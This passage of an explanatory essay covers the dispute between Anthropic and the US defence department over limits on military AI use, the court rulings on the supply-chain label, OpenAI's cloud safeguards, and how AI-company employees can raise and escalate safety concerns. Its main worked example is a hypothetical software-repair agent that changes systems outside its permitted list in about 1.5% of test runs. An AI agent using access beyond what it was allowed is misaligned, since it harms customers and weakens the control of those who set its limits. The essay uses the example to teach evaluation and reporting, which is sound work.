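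There is also a practical argument for allowing any lawful use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that armed forces face too much uncertainty if the supplier of a critical tool keeps control over lawful uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time to ask for exceptions. If that is accurate, an officer under attack might have had to wait for the company's permission.

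This is a strong argument about surveillance policy. Congress should decide whether the government may analyse the data it buys about everyone, and knowing how to build a language model gives nobody a special right to make that decision. But Congress wrote the existing rules before anyone could analyse data in this way, so its silence is poor evidence that it chose to allow the practice. Voters also can't correct a reading of the law that officials keep secret.

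The argument is weaker against the objection that the model doesn't work well enough. Amodei told the department that his proposals came from knowledge of how Claude fails and that he wasn't second-guessing the department's operational expertise. The department tests each new Claude model before approving it for use, so it could have checked his claim.

A supplier's refusal also cannot block a use if the customer can buy from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch. But switching takes time. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September, more than six months after the ban, the department was still preparing to finish moving its classified work off Anthropic's models. If every leading developer insisted on the same limits, the department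 would have no alternative supplier.

### Two courts on the supply-chain label

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts. A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic in August. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it in September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the fullest account of that ruling outside the opinion.

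| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A 2010 law on sensitive military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic's criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
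| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The judges also drew different conclusions from the same evidence. The government first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but later conceded that the company couldn't reach a model once the department had installed it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California saw this as one of several changes of story which suggested that the official reasons were a pretext. It also noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The D.C. Circuit thought there was still a risk, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the department will need new versions. It didn't doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

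On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks this one will probably succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, the court had not announced a decision, and the designation under the 2018 act remained in force.

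Neither court decided whether the military may use AI to analyse Americans' purchased data, or whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets. An official can cite the September ruling as authority for the department to exclude a supplier that insists on limits, but not as evidence that the limits were unnecessary.

### Can OpenAI's safeguards hold the limits?

OpenAI says it also relies on safeguards outside the contract. The department can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, where the company runs its own safety filters and can update them. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will also be "in the loop". This is an advantage over Anthropic's arrangement, since Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude.

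OpenAI argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons from the cloud, because such weapons would need software running on the device. Astral Codex Ten answers that a model in a data centre could steer a drone over a communications link, much as a human pilot does. The expert the critics consulted doubted that the department would give OpenAI's staff a meaningful role in sensitive operations. OpenAI hasn't published enough about its filters for outsiders to judge them.

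The critics think the filters could work only if OpenAI may use them to block some lawful requests. Filters that stop only unlawful requests do nothing once the department's lawyers have approved a use. But blocking lawful requests would give OpenAI much the same power that Hegseth refused to let Anthropic keep. The department may have accepted this, but none of the published clauses confirms it.

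The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes OpenAI's position less secure. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same supply chain risk designation. OpenAI can change its filters while the department is using the model, which is more direct control than Anthropic had. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether the ruling could extend even to a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer over unpaid bills.

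OpenAI told the government that Anthropic shouldn't receive the label. In July it restated its bans on mass domestic surveillance, on directing autonomous weapons and on high-stakes automated decisions, and it now supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A statute would answer the government's objection that companies shouldn't set the limits, and the department couldn't change it alone.

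### What employees did

On 13 March, some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. They did so "in their personal capacities", according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The ban they opposed might bring their own employers more business. Anthropic was asking the court to suspend the designation while the case continued, and the judges refused on 8 April. OpenAI's management also opposed the designation, but the company kept its contract.

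Such a brief lets employees object to a policy in public without disclosing anything confidential, but it doesn't help someone who has evidence about a particular deployment.

### What could an employee without clearance report?

Suppose the water company's engineer takes a job testing models at an AI company with an "all lawful purposes" contract. She has no security clearance, so she can't see what the department uses the models for, but she may still know a good deal about the models.

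| What she knows | What she can show | Where she could take it |
|---|---|---|
| The model often mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones | Her test results | The safety team, then the officials who oversee the contract |
| Her company has loosened a filter that enforced a published limit | The record of the change | The company's lawyers or board |
| The published contract leaves a use open | The public text | Anyone, including Congress and the press |
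| A cleared colleague seems troubled by a classified use | Almost nothing | Back to the colleague, who can use the intelligence channels |

She shouldn't press the colleague for details, because he could commit a crime by answering.

California's whistleblower laws would help her only partly, because they do little to protect someone who reports a danger in a federal use of AI that the department's lawyers consider lawful.

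A federal statute on defence contractors, section 4701 of Title 10 of the US Code, may suit her better. It protects employees who report a violation of law related to a defence contract, gross mismanagement of the contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to an inspector general, a member of Congress, the department's contract officials, or managers at their company who handle misconduct. The statute doesn't cover reports to the press, and it has exceptions for work with the intelligence agencies.

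Her best complaint would probably be about testing. OpenAI's contract, citing Directive 3000.09, says that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must pass rigorous tests in realistic environments before deployment. If her new employer's contract has the same clause and she knows that nobody has run those tests, she can report a specific failure without deciding what "appropriate" human judgment means. An official could check her claim without telling her anything secret. If she objects instead that the department has misread surveillance law, she will be in much the same position as the phone company technician who doubted the meaning of "relevant".

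Astral Codex Ten advises employees to ask for as much of the contract as they can get and to review it with a lawyer. The questions it suggests include who decides whether a use is unlawful, whether the filters will block any lawful use, and what happens if the two sides disagree. Legal privilege generally keeps conversations with a lawyer confidential, but it doesn't allow anyone to give classified material to a lawyer without clearance.

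Asking how the military used Claude also carried a risk for Anthropic. One of its executives had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, this was the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the ban, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use. Michael still cited the executive's question as a reason to doubt that the software would keep working. Other suppliers may now discourage their staff from asking what the military does with their models. The people who know most about how a model fails may then never learn that it is being used for something they would have warned against.

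## How can an insider judge whether an approval answers a particular concern?

An employee without a security clearance can learn little about how the military uses her company's model. She can usually learn much more about an ordinary commercial deployment, where six questions can help her decide whether an approval addresses her concern.

Suppose an evaluator at a frontier developer tests an agent that repairs software for business customers. Each customer lists the systems the agent may change. In 3 of her 200 test runs (1.5%), the agent changed a system that wasn't on the list. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 4.3% (the 95% confidence interval). Customers start 10,000 runs a day, so if the tests resemble real use, the agent changes unlisted systems in about 150 runs a day, with a range of about 50 to 430.

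The company's executives approved the release. A government tester also approved the model but examined only misuse by customers, such as a criminal asking for help with hacking.

### Six questions to ask in order

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the approval cover this version and this use? | Look at what the approver tested | Ask for a decision, because nobody has made one yet |
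| Did the approver test for this hazard? | Compare the approver's results with her own | Give the approval no weight on this hazard |
| Did the approver have her evidence? | Ask how the approver weighed it | Send it |
| Has anything changed since? | Ask for a review of the change | Treat the decision as current |
| Can she see the reasoning? | Check whether it deals with her evidence | Ask someone with access whether it does |
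| Can the decision be reviewed? | Request a review and agree on a date | Consider an outside authority sooner |

The table starts with facts she can look up and ends with matters other people control. If an early answer is "no", she may not need to argue about how much risk is acceptable. For example, if she had tested a newer version than the one the executives approved, she could ask for a decision on the newer one. In this case, the version and the use both match what the executives approved.

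The government's approval gives her no evidence about whether the agent strays, because the tester didn't examine that. The executives did see a relevant test, in which the agent completed 50 runs without leaving the permitted systems. But an agent that strays in 1.5% of runs, the rate in her test, would have about a 47% chance of completing 50 runs without straying. The two tests are therefore compatible, and together they show 3 cases in 250 runs, or 1.2%.

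She ran her tests after the release, so the executives didn't have her evidence. Usage has also grown. The executives expected 500 runs a day, which at the rate she found would mean seven or eight stray actions instead of 150. In other cases the company may have changed its standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its policy on catastrophic risks, had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, less than three years after version 1.0. A model that the company approved under one version might not meet the requirements of the next.

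The evaluator can read the executives' summary of their decision but not the government tester's report. A colleague who has read the report could confirm that it covers only misuse. If the reasons were classified, she would need to use the separate channels for secret information. If she has new evidence, she can take it to her company's safety committee, which can reopen a release decision.

### Why the approvers should see the evidence first

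The executives can switch the agent off today, and they can't weigh test results they haven't seen. They may also know something that explains the results. The confidence interval accounts for chance in a small sample, but not for the possibility that her tests were unlike typical customer runs. If she chose tasks likely to make the agent stray, and only one customer run in ten resembles them, the true figure might be closer to 15 events a day than 150. The executives have the usage records that would show how many customer runs resemble her tests.

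Telling them also guards against the unilateralist's curse, because other people can catch any mistake before she acts on it alone. A colleague could read the three logs first, in case one customer's list was out of date. A larger test would also help. If the agent strayed in 30 of 2,000 runs, the interval would narrow to between about 1.1% and 2.1%. But if that test took two weeks, the agent might stray about 2,100 times in the meantime. She should send the first results now, labeled as preliminary, and run more tests while she waits.

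In her message, she should give the version, the number of runs, the interval and the three logs, and admit that she doesn't know how closely the tests resemble real use. She should ask whether the executives considered this hazard, what result would change their decision, and when they will reply. If she writes only that the agent is unsafe, they may just answer that the company has already approved it.

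She shouldn't go to the executives first if someone could be badly hurt before they reply, or if she has good reason to think they would destroy the logs. An authority that can act quickly would then be a better choice.

### What the executives' answers would justify

The evaluator would be most reassured by a fact she didn't know. For example, customers' versions might include a filter, missing from her test setup, that stops the agent from reaching unlisted systems. ChatGPT's usual instructions and software had a similar effect in OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face attack. If the filter stops 99% of attempts, 150 events a day would fall to one or two. The evaluator should ask to repeat her tests with the filter on. If it works that well and the remaining events are minor, she can reasonably drop the matter.

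The executives might instead retrain the agent and report that it has completed 200 runs without straying. That would be limited evidence of a fix, because an agent that still strayed in 1.5% of runs would have about a 5% chance of completing 200 clean runs, and one that strayed in 0.5% would have about a 37% chance. To be about 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%, or ten events a day, the company would need roughly 3,000 clean runs. She should ask for the larger test before she accepts that the problem is fixed, and for limits on the agent until then.

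They might also read the logs and accept the risk because all three changes were harmless and easy to undo. That is a serious answer, but three cases are too few to show how bad the others could be. If one stray action in 20 did serious damage, customers would suffer seven or eight damaging incidents a day, yet there would still be about an 86% chance that all three logged actions were harmless. She could ask the company to examine a few hundred stray actions from real use.

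If it does and finds almost no damage, but she still thinks the risk is too high, she and the executives now disagree about how much risk is acceptable, not about the evidence. She can record her dissent, ask the safety committee to look again, or refuse to work on the agent. She would have a weak case for going to a newspaper. A report to a regulator would be easier to defend if the agent gets into the systems of people who aren't customers, since they never agreed to the risk and can't switch the agent off.

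If the executives reply only that a government tester has cleared the model, or that the launch schedule is fixed, they haven't addressed the logs. She should then take the same evidence to the safety committee or the board, attach the reply, and ask for an answer by a date that reflects the danger. If the committee or board won't examine the evidence either, an external report becomes reasonable, though her legal protection for making it depends on the statute.

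If the executives order her to delete the logs or hide the result from the government tester, she should see a lawyer before doing anything else.

### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

The evaluator may reasonably worry about what will happen to her if she escalates the concern. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied how whistleblowers had fared in other industries. They picked 30 cases, dating from 1978 to 2020, at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project. They typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic sources to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the reporting. They give a range where some cases were unclear.

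| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had a moral motive, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Reported internally first | 50% |
| Made their last report to someone outside | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Gained in their career | 17–30% |

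At least ten of these whistleblowers held a grudge and still had something real to report, so an employee's dislike of her boss isn't a good reason for an approver to dismiss her report.

The study can't show how often reporting works, because it includes only people whose reports succeeded. Selecting famous cases probably distorts the retaliation figure too, since a dismissal gets more attention than a polite reply. Even if the lists were representative, with only 30 cases the true retaliation rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 81%.

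Beri and Baker compare their results with two studies that didn't rely on lists of famous cases. One, of British whistleblowers, also found that people turn to more independent, external recipients as they continue to raise their concerns. The other covered 26 people who had sued pharmaceutical companies for fraud. Half of them reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

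### Is it safer to report internally?

Finance has larger sets of records. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI insiders and campaigns for their protection, cites two figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). About 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, but people who did so made up 95% of the commission's documented retaliation cases.

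The two figures describe different groups, so their ratio is only a rough guide. If the groups were the same, people who started internally would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation. Part of the difference arises because a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. Neither figure measures the share of all internal reporters who suffer retaliation, which is the number the evaluator most needs.

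The National Whistleblower Center, a US non-profit, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially if company lawyers handle the reports. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) passes on this advice and recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern. Avoiding internal channels makes sense for an accountant whose managers are committing fraud, since they already know about it and her report would only warn them. The evaluator, by contrast, is reporting test results as part of her job, not accusing anyone, and the executives can't correct a problem that nobody has told them about. Her risk probably rises if she gets a bad answer and goes over their heads, so she should see a lawyer first.

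Some evidence also suggests that internal reporting helps companies. AIWI's *AI Companies* describes a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms. Firms with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. Well-run firms may attract more reports and break fewer laws, so the study doesn't prove that the reports prevented anything. Ganz and Koch cite an estimate that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Fraud breaks a law and usually leaves a victim with a loss, while an agent that strays in 1.5% of runs may do neither, so AI companies may find reports about such an agent harder to assess.

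### What the laboratories' policies offer

By January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had published reporting policies, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not, according to AIWI.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is the more comprehensive policy. It applies to employees, interns and outside workers, and separates safety concerns from misconduct. People can report either through an anonymous line. When someone escalates a safety concern, compliance staff and subject experts check whether "the right decision makers" have decided "based on sufficient information". They can then pass the concern to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee.

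This process would suit the evaluator well if the executives hadn't yet seen her logs. It would help her much less if they had read them and disagreed, because the compliance team could conclude that the right people had made an informed decision. OpenAI says the process isn't a formal investigation. AIWI found no way to appeal and no clear indication of how independent the compliance team is from executives. OpenAI aims to reply to misconduct reports within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days, but it sets no deadline for safety concerns, so the evaluator should suggest one.

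OpenAI also lets staff report to outside authorities without telling the company first, and promises not to retaliate if they do so in good faith. That promise may be hard to enforce. AIWI points out that internal policies don't normally create legal rights, and that American employment contracts usually let the company dismiss people freely. A worker would often have to rely on a statute instead.

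Anthropic's published policy is narrower and covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If the evaluator worked there, she would first have to show that an agent straying from its permitted systems might break that policy. AIWI explains that reports go to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president if they concern the officer's own behaviour. If the officer had helped approve the release, it isn't obvious whether disagreeing with his decision would count as a complaint about his behaviour, so she could ask before filing. Anthropic staff also have a general forum for safety concerns and an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*.

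In survey answers reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four companies said their policies protect people who report in good faith without being certain. But staff may not know this or believe it. Many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed didn't know about their company's reporting system or didn't understand it. One AI employee quoted in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Staff have little evidence to check such fears against, because none of the six developers AIWI assessed had published figures on how the reports it received turned out.

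### Advice before any document leaves the company

The evaluator can send her logs to the executives over the company's own systems without consulting a lawyer, but she needs to consult one before sending a file, screenshot or extract anywhere else, including her personal email. Under OpenAI's policy, taking documents outside its IT system counts as theft "unless protected by law". The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets may help her if she goes to an official or a lawyer, but not if she goes to the press.

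Even with her own lawyer, an insider can begin by describing the problem and asking what she may safely hand over. The company's lawyers can't advise her on this, because they act for the company.

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how uncertain these limits can be. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Another, Mikita Balesni, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the researchers' letter, which AP reported.

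In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. The company hasn't published its evidence.

OpenAI's written promise about external reports covers government bodies, so it would do little to protect someone who had shared information with METR, which isn't one. An employee who deals with outside evaluators should get written instructions on what she may share. An evaluator also shouldn't assume that she may send her logs to CAISI, the government tester. CAISI enforces no law, so a lawyer should check whether a report to it would be protected.

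AIWI's Contact Hub puts insiders in touch with specialist non-profits and lawyers, some of whom work for free, and its Defense Grants offer financial support. Its Third Opinion service lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent technical experts without revealing confidential information. The service and the insider choose the experts together. The evaluator could ask how many clean runs would show that a company had fixed a fault that appears in about 1% of runs, without naming the company, the model or the customers.

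An expert who hasn't seen the logs can check her reasoning but not her data. In a small industry, a very specific question might also reveal who is asking. Legal privilege doesn't normally cover a conversation with a technical expert. AIWI isn't neutral about employers. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a Fortune commentary that AIWI's founder co-wrote, sided with the researchers OpenAI had fired. She can still use the service, but she may want a second opinion from a lawyer who has no part in the campaign.

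She should also ask the lawyer how long she could manage without a salary. Wilson and colleagues report that federal officials took nearly four years to investigate a retaliation complaint by John Barnett, who had raised concerns at Boeing, and that his case was still unresolved three years after that.
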